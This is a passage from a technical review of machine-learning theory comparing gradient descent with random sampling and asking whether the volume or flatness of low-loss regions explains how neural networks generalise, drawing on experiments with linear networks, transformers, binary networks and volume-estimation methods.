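In deep linear networks, many different solutions can satisfy the limit on the largest Hessian eigenvalue. *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold* (2026) considers solutions that divide the target's largest singular value s evenly among L layers. The largest eigenvalue is then L × s^(2−2/L), and the weights for the other singular values can vary without changing it. With three layers and s = 10, it is about 65, so gradient descent needs a learning rate below about 0.031 to settle at such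 a solution. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that in linear networks, the tendency towards flat solutions becomes a tendency towards balanced layers. Balancing the layers can change the weights without changing the function the network computes.

A large learning rate also changes the effect of label noise. With learning rate η, the mean squared distance from the minimum along a direction with curvature h is proportional to 1/(2 − ηh). For η = 0.1, this is nearly ten times as large at h = 18 as at h = 1, so the drift acts mainly on the directions with the highest curvature. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) proves that training approaches a stationary point of the loss plus a sharpness penalty. As the learning rate increases, this penalty gives more weight to large Hessian eigenvalues.

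### Small initial weights

In Springer and colleagues' linear theory, the network learns in stages, starting with the largest singular values. These stages depend on small initial weights. If a two-layer network represents a singular value s by the product a of two equal weights, then a grows at the rate 2a(s − a) under very small gradient steps. This growth is exponential at first, and faster when s is larger.

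If a starts at one millionth, a singular value of 2 is half learned at time 3.6 and a singular value of 0.2 at time 30.5. For most of the time between these two points, the network is close to rank one. But if a starts at 0.1, the smaller value is already half learned at the start, and the stages overlap.

Gradient descent can limit a network's rank when the weights start near zero, where the network's function is very simple. The weights grow faster in response to strong patterns in the data than to weak ones, so if a low-rank function fits the data, training can reach it before higher ranks develop. Because λ tends to rise with rank, training can reach a solution with low λ for reasons that don't involve volume.

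*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reviews similar results for deep matrix factorisation and for some nonlinear networks. In these cases, training passes close to a series of saddle points, where the slope is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction.

The explanation depends on the scale of the initial weights. In HaoChen and colleagues' network, gradient descent from large weights finds a fit close to its starting point, measured by the change in the squared weights, and that fit need not be sparse. Label noise is one way to remove this dependence.

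### The maximum-margin bias

In classification, gradient descent can favour solutions with a large margin. In a linear classifier, the margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Once the classifier separates the training examples correctly, larger weights lower the usual loss by making its predictions more confident, so the weights keep growing. HaoChen and colleagues cite proofs that gradient descent maximises the margin in linear networks and in networks whose outputs scale with their weights, such as ReLU networks.

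For example, suppose a linear classifier with two weights must give positive outputs for the inputs (1, 0) and (2, 1). Any weight direction from about −63° to 90° works. If we draw directions at random and keep those that work, they spread evenly over this range, but gradient descent moves towards 0°, the direction with the largest margin.

Here, the classifier comes to need smaller weights to reach a given level of confidence. The bias comes from the direction in which the weights grow, although a large margin may let them change more before the classifier fails. The local λ doesn't apply to the limit of this path, because the loss has no minimum at any finite setting of the weights.

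### Tracking λ during training

Experiments can test whether training resembles Bayesian learning even if their mechanisms differ. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to compress six inputs into two numbers and then reconstruct the inputs. Each input has two weights, which define an arrow in the plane. Training often pauses at solutions where the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon.

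The five-cornered solution has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.069, while the six-cornered one has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. The free energy formula predicts that Bayesian learning will move from the first to the second once there are about 600 examples. Samples from the posterior showed this change between 600 and 700.

SGD also moved towards lower loss and higher estimated λ when Chen and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 examples, but they never saw it move from five corners to six. They suggest that distance or a high barrier between the two regions could prevent the move.

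The similarity in the other transitions is weak evidence that training follows a posterior, because gradient descent lowers the loss whether or not it does, and in this network lower-loss solutions generally have higher λ. Chen and colleagues also chose their starting points to make transitions visible. Some runs began near four-cornered solutions, and others began at samples from the posterior for 100 examples.

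The results are less orderly in transformers. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the estimated λ in a language model with about 3 million weights and divided training into stages at the points where λ levelled off. The model first learned which word pieces tend to follow which, then common short phrases, and then how to continue a phrase that had appeared earlier in the text.

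λ usually rose between stages, but it fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while the model was beginning to form the parts that continue repeated phrases. In the path from simple to complex solutions that Chen and colleagues describe, λ only rises. Lowering λ at a constant loss would lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that nobody has a full theoretical account of such stages.

They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its λ fell substantially, and the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Many of the scaling weights in its final normalisation layer had shrunk to zero, which made the output insensitive to many other weights and may explain part of the fall in λ.

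Here, lower effective dimension clearly went with greater brittleness to changed inputs. The stages show that λ can be used to detect changes in a network's internal structure, but Hoogland and colleagues leave open for future work whether changes in λ cause any of these structural changes.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the connection with the posterior more directly. They trained many identical small networks to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD solutions were more concentrated in one cluster than SGLD samples, which stood in for the posterior. Their theory explains this by differences in how easily SGD can reach each region. After they corrected for these differences, the two distributions nearly matched, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

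The correction depends on a length scale chosen by comparing the theory's predictions with the observed SGD solutions, so the close match partly results from fitting. The theory also assumes large batches, an approximate steady state and a nearly constant λ within each region. The experiment therefore supports a local resemblance between SGD and the posterior, but it doesn't show that SGD finds regions across the whole landscape in proportion to their posterior mass.

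### Choosing between two algorithms

A stronger test is to change λ and see whether training reaches a different solution. Wang and Murfet (2026) tried this in *Patterning*, using transformers that judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. A network can check the nesting or only check that there are equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The training data contained no strings on which these methods disagree, so both could reach perfect training accuracy. On a test made up of strings where they do disagree, the score is close to 1 for a network that checks the nesting and close to 0 for one that only counts.

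Wang and Murfet estimated how giving each training example more weight would change λ at each kind of solution. They then made two new datasets by adding examples that should raise λ for one method more than for the other. The added examples included no strings on which the methods disagree. For each dataset they trained 100 networks, using ten random starting points and ten orderings of the data.

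| Training data | Intended change | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More strings that are nested except for extra closing parentheses | Raise λ for nesting | 0.004 |
| More strings with nearly equal counts that spend longer with closing parentheses ahead | Raise λ for counting | 0.497 |

Every network learned to count after the first change, and more of them learned to check the nesting after the second. Both shifts were in the intended direction, which is the best evidence here that λ can help predict which solution SGD reaches.

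One prediction about λ itself failed, though. The second dataset was supposed to raise λ for counting, but λ fell for both methods, and more for nesting. The difference between the methods still changed in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that their estimate, which assumes very small changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large.

The added examples also changed the gradients from the first step of training. A string that is nested except for extra closing parentheses at the end may be a good example for learning to count. The results could then come from the network learning to count faster, rather than from the volume around the finished solution.

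The mixture of methods on the original data is another reason for caution. Under the free energy formula, one method should usually dominate unless the λ values are almost equal or the smaller terms cancel the difference. A mixture is easier to explain if the starting point determines which basin a run falls into. Wang and Murfet call the match between SGD and the posterior a hypothesis. A more direct test of that hypothesis would change the λ values while keeping the two methods' early learning speeds equal.

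## Random sampling compared with gradient descent

Changing the training data, as Wang and Murfet did, changes both the loss landscape and the path training takes through it. Guess-and-check draws random weights until some fit the training data, so it follows no path and finds solutions in proportion to their volume. If these networks do as well on new inputs as networks trained by gradient descent, volume is enough to explain generalisation. If they do worse, gradient descent must be reaching solutions that occupy little of the low-loss volume.

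### Versions of the volume hypothesis

Researchers have tested several claims under the name "volume hypothesis". Chiang and colleagues claimed that randomly drawn networks generalise about as well as trained ones, making the bias of SGD secondary. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) state the hypothesis as the claim that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well have much more volume than those that don't. This version doesn't compare random sampling with SGD, and whether it is true depends on the accuracy required to count as generalising well. If random fits average 83% on new images and trained networks average 96%, networks scoring above 75% may make up most of the volume, and those scoring above 95% hardly any.

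In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) also define the hypothesis by test error. They point out that *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* deal with the volume of basins with low training error. They doubt that volume can be a basic explanation, because the same weight settings generalise well or badly depending on the correct answers for new inputs. They see the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias.

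Guess-and-check is also extremely slow. Random labelling would fit 32 training images with two classes about once in 4.3 billion tries, and 30 images with ten classes once in 10³⁰ tries. Random networks can do better because they favour simple functions, but the number of draws needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples. Experiments have therefore relied on approximations, tiny datasets or indirect measurements of volume.

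### Comparing the probabilities of functions

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis compared the two methods one function at a time. They repeatedly trained networks with SGD and its variants until the networks made no training errors, and estimated how often training produced each function. They then compared each function's frequency with its Bayesian posterior probability, which is the chance that guess-and-check would return that function.

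The two sets of probabilities correlated well. A tiny fraction of functions had most of the posterior probability, and SGD mostly found those same functions. The paper concludes that SGD behaves roughly like a Bayesian sampler and is "not itself the primary source of inductive bias".

The posterior probabilities are less certain than the SGD frequencies. Peleg and Hein (2024) object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the approximation behind them requires infinitely wide networks. A close correlation can also hide differences that matter for test error. For example, if guess-and-check returned a function with 2% test error 30% of the time and one with 10% test error 70% of the time, and SGD did the reverse, the average test error would be 7.6% for guess-and-check and 4.4% for SGD. Yet each probability would differ by a factor of only about 2.3, which is hard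 to see among probabilities that span many orders of magnitude. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* acknowledges "second order effects" of this kind.

### Guess-and-check on small image tasks

Chiang and colleagues ran guess-and-check, drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The ordinary loss doesn't allow a fair comparison between random and trained networks, because scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that fits the data lowers the loss without changing the network's classifications. They therefore divided each network's output by the product of its layers' norms before calculating the loss. Random and trained networks with similar normalised losses had similar test errors.

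Peleg and Hein traced this result to the starting weights. They used 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7 and produced 2,000 versions of LeNet, a small image classifier, with each method. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% on test images and guess-and-check 82.8%. Kaiming initialisation, the standard choice, scales each layer's random weights to suit the layer's size. It raised SGD's average to 96.3% but did not improve guess-and-check, because rescaling a layer doesn't change these networks' decisions.

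Large starting weights hurt SGD because they make the outputs large. When the correct class leads by 1 unit of output, the slope of the loss is about 0.27. When it leads by 20, the loss and its slope are both about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so training practically stops. SGD from large weights therefore stops soon after it fits the images, while the decision boundary is still close to some of them. Chiang and colleagues had in effect compared random networks with networks that SGD had only partly trained.

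Peleg and Hein found that SGD had higher test accuracy than guess-and-check at the same normalised loss. For this comparison, they stopped SGD after a single pass through the data, when its normalised losses resembled those of random networks. With further training, SGD keeps improving the margin after it has fitted every image, while guess-and-check stops at its first success. Random networks with equally large margins might do just as well as properly trained ones. Peleg and Hein could not test this fully, because properly trained networks had much lower normalised losses than almost any random network.

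They also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. Test accuracy rose in almost every case, and the final networks resembled those that SGD reached from ordinary starting points. SGD could therefore reach better solutions from these networks, but guess-and-check rarely found such solutions itself.

#### Wider and deeper networks

Chiang and colleagues also reported that random networks generalise better when they are wider. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the normalisation. A 16 × 16 identity matrix has a norm of 4 and a 64 × 64 identity matrix has a norm of 8, although neither stretches its input. Dividing by the norm therefore treats wide and narrow networks differently. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how sharply the output responds to the input, wider networks generalised worse at a fixed normalised loss.

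Average test accuracy avoids the problem because it needs no normalisation. Peleg and Hein measured it for three types of network on pairs of classes, using up to 32 training images from MNIST and up to 24 from CIFAR-10. Width generally made little difference to the accuracy of random networks or their chance of fitting the data, but networks trained with SGD became more accurate as width increased. Adding layers made random networks less accurate, and it either reduced the accuracy of SGD-trained networks or made no difference, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

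These experiments are clear evidence that guess-and-check and gradient descent don't perform equally well when data are scarce. They can't show what happens with hundreds or thousands of images, because guess-and-check would never finish.

### Measuring volume without waiting for a lucky draw

Statistical physicists face a similar problem when they count how many arrangements of a material have a given energy, a count they call the density of states. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, illustrate the difficulty with a network of only 100 weights, each either 1 or −1. The weights have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible settings, and checking them all at one per nanosecond would take more than 10¹³ years.

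The Wang–Landau method estimates the counts with a self-correcting random walk. Suppose we group all weight settings into cells by training and test accuracy, and let g be the estimated size of a cell.

1. Start with g = 1 for every cell and set a factor f to about 2.718.
2. Flip a few weights at random and calculate the new network's two accuracies.
3. If the new cell has a smaller g than the current one, accept the change. Otherwise accept it with probability g(current)/g(new).
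4. Multiply g by f for the cell the walk is now in, and record the visit.
5. When the walk has visited every cell about equally often, replace f with its square root, clear the record of visits and continue.
6. Stop when f is very close to 1.

The walk visits large cells more often at first, which raises their g and makes later moves into them less likely. Suppose one cell contains a million settings and another contains ten, and each step proposes any setting with equal probability. An ordinary random walk spends about one step in 100,000 in the small cell. Once the estimates are right, the walk accepts every proposal to enter the small cell but only one in 100,000 proposals to leave it, so it spends equal time in both. The final values of g give the relative sizes of the cells, including those that guess-and-check would never reach.

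#### Results that favour volume

Ge Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied the method to points from two intertwined spirals. The training set had 40 points, and the networks had between 116 and 258 weights, including biases. At each training loss, he calculated the average test accuracy over the whole volume of the permitted box. He compared this average with the test accuracy of networks trained to the same loss by Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The volume average was between 83% and 87%, while the trained networks scored between 71% and 78%.

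Here random sampling clearly beat gradient descent. But Zhang used only one learning rate and computed each gradient from all the data, and Chiang and colleagues' results show how much a weak baseline can matter. Among networks that fitted every training point, the test accuracy that occupied the most volume rose with depth and fell with width. Zhang found the effect of width counter-intuitive. But average test accuracy at a given training loss was about two points higher for the wider networks, which had also reached lower training losses.

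Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this work to a range of classification and regression tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, where entropy means the logarithm of volume. They replaced the random changes with molecular dynamics, which treats the weights as moving particles and uses the slope of the loss as a force. Using the slope makes the exploration more efficient, and the Wang–Landau correction still recovers the volumes.

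At low training loss, networks in most of the volume usually performed similarly to or better than networks trained with carefully optimised SGD on test data. In one of the tasks, the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough, and the published version of *High-entropy Advantage* (2026) reports that the advantage was larger in narrower networks. The evidence that volume explains generalisation is therefore weakest in wide networks, where generalisation is most puzzling.

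*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, by the same group, reports a larger advantage in networks that grok. It compares gradient training to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as a glass, with the weights trapped in solutions that don't generalise. An optimiser based on the Wang–Landau method removed the delay before generalisation and found generalising solutions with large weights.

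*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) tests whether high-volume solutions also retain what they have learned during further training. The networks first learned modular arithmetic, then had to memorise new, noisy data. Networks sampled from the large-volume part of the landscape kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, fell to about 75%. This supports the link between volume and sturdiness under further training, for which random noise is a poor test.

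The sturdier networks also had a higher effective rank, meaning their weight matrices used more directions. *The Grokked Illusion* suggests that richer internal features make these networks sturdier. This seems to conflict with the idea that solutions using few weights occupy large regions. However, weights that don't affect the output can take random values, which also raise a matrix's effective rank, so effective rank doesn't show how many directions the function needs.

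### Up to 600 training examples

Peleg and Hein found an advantage for SGD with at most 32 examples, while Yang, Zhang and colleagues found an advantage for volume with more examples. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement, so they measured both methods on training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images.

The experiments used ten-class tasks from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing photographs. The base network had one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights. A deeper version had a second convolutional layer, and a wider one had twice as many hidden units and 151,862 weights. Every weight was either 1 or −1, so measuring volume meant counting weight settings.

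To make the calculation feasible, it was limited to networks with at most five training errors and test accuracies in a range 10 percentage points wide. Trial runs located the peak. The accuracy range was divided into overlapping parts, each with a separate random walk, and neighbouring walks could exchange networks. The longest calculation took 645 hours, or nearly four weeks.

Among the networks that fitted all the training data, the number at each accuracy fell so steeply on either side of the peak that random sampling would almost certainly find a network near it. The table therefore gives the accuracy at the peak as the accuracy of random sampling. The second number in each cell is the average accuracy from gradient descent on the full training set. Gradient descent used BinaryConnect, which trains a continuous version of each weight and uses its sign in the network.

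| Dataset and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
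| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

For the base network on MNIST, the gap between gradient descent and random sampling shrank from 30.2 points to 16.6 and then 13.5. Gradient descent was still well ahead with 600 examples, and it did better with 300 than random sampling did with 600.

All the gaps shrank between 30 and 300 examples, but the gap for the deeper network on MNIST then grew from 8.3 points at 300 examples to 12.6 at 600. Pakman and colleagues also trained every network with small batches, which usually gave slightly lower accuracy. In those runs, three of the six gaps grew between 300 and 600 examples, but only by about one point or less, which is small compared with the variation between training runs.

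The trend also depends on how one measures the gap. As both methods improve, the difference in their accuracy has less room to be large. On MNIST, the base network's error rate under random sampling was 1.7 times that under gradient descent with 30 examples, 2.0 times with 300 and 2.2 times with 600. By this measure, the advantage of gradient descent also grew for the other two networks on MNIST between 30 and 600 examples, but it shrank for all three on Fashion-MNIST. It shrank partly because gradient descent failed to improve. The base network it trained on Fashion-MNIST scored 76.5% with 300 examples and 76.4% with 600.

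Pakman and colleagues attribute the narrowing gap to concentration. With few examples, the networks that fit the data differ widely in test accuracy, and gradient descent finds unusually good ones. As the dataset grows, the density curve becomes sharper, so the networks' test accuracies become more alike. The measurements show this sharpening, but a narrow peak could still stay a few points below gradient descent, and 600 examples are too few to tell whether the gap eventually closes.

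The number of examples can't fully explain the earlier disagreement either. Zhang used only 40 points, and his results still favoured volume. The amount of data relative to the size of the network may matter more. His networks had about three to six weights per training point, while the binary base network had about 127 per image even with 600 images. The studies also differ in how they trained their baselines, and only some compared networks at equal training loss.

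Binary networks also simplify the landscape. Their weights can't change by small amounts, so λ and the curvature of the loss don't apply to the counted solutions. Pakman and colleagues say they aimed to isolate geometric effects, not to model large-scale training.

### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Alexander and colleagues proved that guess-and-check can fail and can succeed at recovering a hidden matrix from a few weighted sums of its entries. In their experiments, the matrix was 5 by 5 with rank one, and the training data consisted of 15 such sums. Infinitely many matrices agree with 15 sums of 25 entries, so a method can recover the right one only if it favours low-rank matrices. The network represents its guess as a product of weight matrices, sometimes with a nonlinear function between them.

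Guess-and-check, which keeps only the random draws that fit the training sums, fails as the layers become wider. The entries of a randomly drawn product approach independent normal variables, so the training sums carry no information about the sums left out of training. Alexander and colleagues prove that guess-and-check becomes no better than a single random draw that ignores the data, with a difference of order 1/√k at width k. For a two-layer linear network with small initial weights, an earlier theorem shows that gradient descent recovers the matrix under suitable conditions on the sums, however wide the network is, so in this case random sampling provably cannot replace gradient descent.

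The success depends on depth. When we multiply many random square matrices together, the largest singular value becomes much larger than the others, so the product is close to rank one. If the hidden matrix also has rank one, almost every random product that fits the sums is close to it. The probability of failure is of order 1/d for a network with d layers. The same tendency would presumably make a hidden matrix of higher rank harder to recover by random sampling.

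Experiments agreed with both theorems. Random sampling got worse with width in two-layer networks and better with depth up to ten layers. The pattern also held for leaky ReLU units, which the theorems don't cover. Guess-and-check took too long with ordinary ReLU units because they so often set entries to zero.

The theorem on width assumes an activation function that changes sign with its input, such as tanh, and a fixed limit on the training loss as the width grows. Guess-and-check might still work at each width if that limit were stricter. The independence also comes from the task, because each column of the matrix is the network's response to a different input, and those inputs have nothing in common. Two photographs of the same digit, by contrast, overlap, and a wide random network tends to give them similar outputs. This may be why Peleg and Hein found that extra width didn't hurt random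 networks, and why the wider binary networks in Pakman and colleagues' experiments mostly did slightly better.

### A guarantee for continuous weights

Buzaglo and colleagues proved that guess-and-check generalises when a narrow teacher network exists, but their result for deep networks requires weights stored with a limited number of bits. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) extend the result to ReLU networks of any depth with continuous weights drawn uniformly from a box.

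With continuous weights, an exact copy of the teacher has no volume, so Madhow and Wang count the networks whose weights are close to those of a copy. This count is large only if the teacher still works after small changes to its weights. Their proof guarantees less volume for a fragile teacher than for a sturdy one of the same size, which makes part of the link between brittleness and volume precise.

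For a teacher with width w and depth d, and a student with width W and depth D, the test error after n examples is at most of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the teacher has width 5 and depth 2 and the student has width 1,000 and depth 10, wdWD is 100,000, while the student has about 9 million weights. But the omitted factors are large. With 100 inputs between −1 and 1, weights in the same range and a permitted output error of 0.01, the general formula requires about 32 million examples for a test error below 10%, even leaving out a constant that grows with the number of inputs and outputs. So the theorem describes how the error scales but doesn't explain how well a network this size performs on a realistic dataset.

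The bound also grows with the student's width, so for a fixed dataset it gives no useful guarantee for very wide networks. This is compatible with the failure that Alexander and colleagues proved.

Madhow and Wang allow some of the training labels to be wrong, even if an adversary chooses them. When a fraction ε of the labels is wrong and the student is deep enough, its error is at most of order Wε, where W is its width. For a student of width 1,000, this bound is useful only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

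### Fragile solutions that outnumber sturdy ones

In some models, gradient descent and similar methods succeed because they avoid typical solutions. In *Learning through atypical phase transitions in overparameterized neural networks*, Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2022) studied a network with a fixed random first layer and a second layer of trainable weights, each 1 or −1. A simpler hidden network supplied the labels. They used methods from the physics of disordered materials, which are not fully rigorous, to calculate how the arrangement of solutions changes as the number of weights grows.

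When the network has just enough weights to fit all the data, the solutions are isolated or form very small groups. With more weights, wide regions dense with solutions suddenly appear, and these solutions generalise well. The isolated solutions generalise poorly but remain exponentially more numerous even when the network is highly overparameterised, so guess-and-check would almost always return one of them.

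Baldassi and colleagues then tested four training algorithms on 603 examples. These included a binary version of SGD and simulated annealing, which aims to sample solutions without favouring dense regions. None of the four could fit all the data until the network was large enough for the wide regions to exist, although isolated solutions existed in smaller networks. The time needed to find isolated solutions grows exponentially with network size, so practical algorithms end up in the rare wide regions.

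The reason is the difference between the volume around one solution and the total volume of all solutions. Suppose a network has 2⁶⁰ isolated solutions and one dense region containing 2⁴⁰. A random draw from all these solutions would land in the dense region only about once in a million times, but an algorithm that moves a few weights at a time has a much better chance of reaching it. Here, beren would be right that training ends in wide regions, but the volume hypothesis would still be false, because the isolated, fragile solutions fill most of the volume.

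## Whether volume and flatness predict performance on new inputs

The results of guess-and-check experiments like those of Pakman and colleagues depend on the total volume of all solutions of a given kind. For a single trained network, the size or flatness of the region around it may indicate how well it will do on new inputs, depending partly on whether those inputs resemble the training data.

### Measuring the region around one network

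In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI measure this region with rays, as in EleutherAI's tests on random networks. Each ray starts at the trained weights and runs in a random direction until the network's predictions have changed by a set amount. To estimate the region's volume, they average rⁿ over many rays, where r is the length of a ray and n is the number of weights, and multiply by the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1.

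The change in predictions is the KL divergence from the trained network's own predictions, usually with a cutoff of 0.01. The region therefore contains networks that behave almost identically to the trained one. This is a stricter condition than low loss, and checking it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The ordinary volume can be infinite because some weights have no effect on the predictions, such as those applied to a pixel that is blank in every image. Scherlis and Belrose avoid this by weighting each point by the distribution from which the starting weights were drawn. The weighted volume is the probability that weights drawn at random from that distribution fall in the region.

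With a realistic number of rays, the plain estimate is far too small. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions that extends a distance of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. Its volume is 100⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰, times that of the unit ball. A random ray has components along all the axes, and those along the short axes take it out of the region at a distance of about 1.41, which gives an estimated ratio of 1.41¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰. The average over infinitely many rays would be correct, but nearly all of it comes from rays that point almost exactly along the long axes, and a sample of a few thousand will not include any.

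Scherlis and Belrose therefore steer the rays towards flat directions and correct for the steering. In the example, multiplying each ray's components by 10 along the long axes and by 0.1 along the short ones makes every ray give the exact volume. For large networks, they find the flat directions from the running average of squared gradients that Adam keeps for each weight. With steering, the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, so a larger estimate is almost certainly a better one.

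Even the improved estimates may be much too small. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000. That corresponds to about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits that computers commonly use to store a weight. Either the estimate is far too low or the starting distribution is a very inefficient code for trained weights. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true values.

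#### What the estimates showed

To test whether the estimates reflect generalisation, Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10. They "poisoned" one by also training it to perform poorly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still fitted the ordinary training data, but it generalised worse and had a smaller local volume, with or without steering. The difference also appeared when they measured volume using only training images, on which the two networks performed about equally well.

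For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other network's at around step 30,000, when its losses on the validation and poison images diverged sharply. Local volume also fell throughout the training of Pythia 31M, quickly at first and then more smoothly. Scherlis and Belrose expected this, since a network that has learned more should take more bits to describe. A smaller volume can therefore indicate either useful learning or overfitting.

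We can learn little about effective dimension from these results. When the researchers varied the cutoff, the volume around Pythia 31M scaled with an exponent of about n/2, as it would if every direction were curved. They suggest that using KL divergence or the Gaussian weighting could explain this. Estimating volume from random rays could also produce this exponent by itself. In the ten-weight example with quadratic losses, nearly every random ray has some component along network A's three curved directions, so its length is proportional to √ε. Raising this length to the tenth power gives ε⁵, although the true volume scales as ε^1.5.

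### Better networks in smaller regions

More training data usually makes a network generalise better. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko asked whether more data also leads to larger regions. They trained networks on different fractions of several datasets, then measured every resulting region using the training loss on one small subset. A region included the points on each ray up to where this loss exceeded a threshold, usually 0.1. They scaled the rays to the size of the weights in each layer to reduce the effects of rescaling.

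On MNIST, networks trained on all 60,000 images reached 97.7% test accuracy, while those trained on 60 images reached 67.5%. But when Fan and colleagues measured the loss on just 60 images, the networks trained on 60 had much larger regions. The rays from these networks generally went further than any from the networks trained on the full dataset, so a few unusually long rays don't account for the difference. The result was the same on CIFAR-10. Longer training doesn't seem to explain the difference either, since training on MNIST for many more epochs (passes through the data) hardly changed the volumes.

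These results rule out the claim that a larger region always means better generalisation, but they are compatible with the idea that training favours large regions. A network trained on only 60 images can fit them with a crude rule that leaves many weights free to vary. A better rule also fits those images but needs more precise weights, so training is unlikely to find it. Once the training set includes images that the crude rule gets wrong, that rule's region no longer has low loss, and the better rule's region may then be the largest one left. Similarly, in the free energy calculation, more data eventually favoured the solution with more effective dimensions.

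The regions that training found also shrank as the dataset grew. For the basic MNIST network, the length of the longest ray was roughly proportional to the number of examples raised to the power −0.18, so ten times as much data shortened this ray by about a third. Because the network has about 235,000 weights, the same increase in data reduced the estimated volume by a factor of about 10^43,000.

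#### Comparisons on the same data

The network trained on 60,000 images had information that the other network lacked, and volume on the 60-image subset can't measure the value of that information. Comparing networks trained on the same data avoids this problem. Fan and colleagues made such comparisons and found that smaller batches led to larger regions and higher test accuracy on MNIST. Sharpness-aware minimisation also led to larger regions and modestly higher accuracy.

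Adding mislabelled examples to the training set produced networks that still fitted the original examples but had smaller regions and generalised worse. Even about 3% of extra mislabelled data usually made a noticeable difference, and mislabelled data shrank the regions more than the same amount of correct data did. Most small regions probably contain bad solutions, so searching for small regions would be a poor way to find the excellent solutions that some of them contain.

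The relationship was much noisier among 50 networks that differed only in their starting weights, and its strength depended on the task and the amount of data. Volume is therefore more useful for detecting a large difference in training than for choosing the best of several similar networks.

Modular arithmetic was an exception even on a fixed dataset. When Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 to 5,000 epochs, the training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose sharply and the volume shrank. Cullen and colleagues had found that the estimated λ fell as networks generalised on a similar task. Both results can be right, because a region with fewer curved directions can have less volume if those directions are steeper. Measuring both quantities in the same networks would show whether this happened.

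### The record on flatness

Most researchers have measured flatness instead of volume. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2017), Keskar and colleagues reported that large batches led to sharper minima and worse generalisation. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret et al., 2020) introduced a training method that seeks flatter minima. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The method improved test accuracy on many tasks, which encouraged the view that flatness itself causes good generalisation.

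However, a network can become flatter without changing any of its decisions. Larger weights can shrink the loss and its slope almost to zero, as in Peleg and Hein's experiments with large starting weights, and the curvature shrinks too.

In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) concluded that sharpness must be balanced against another quantity, such as the norm of the weights. They used a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the test error of a network with random noise added to its weights. The bound depends on sharpness, measured by how much the noise raises the training loss, and on the KL divergence between the distribution of noisy weights and a prior. If the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero, larger weights increase this divergence. Enlarging the weights of a classifier that already fits its data would lower the sharpness term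 but raise the divergence.

Flatness can also fail to predict generalisation when the training data is poor. Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, trained thousands of networks while varying their width, batch size, amount of data and share of wrong labels. Some networks trained on wrong labels were very flat but generalised badly. Networks with almost equal Hessian eigenvalues could also differ in test accuracy. The more accurate ones belonged to landscapes where a low-loss path connected separately trained solutions. Yang and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found a correlation between flatness and generalisation because they mostly examined reasonably good networks trained on good data.

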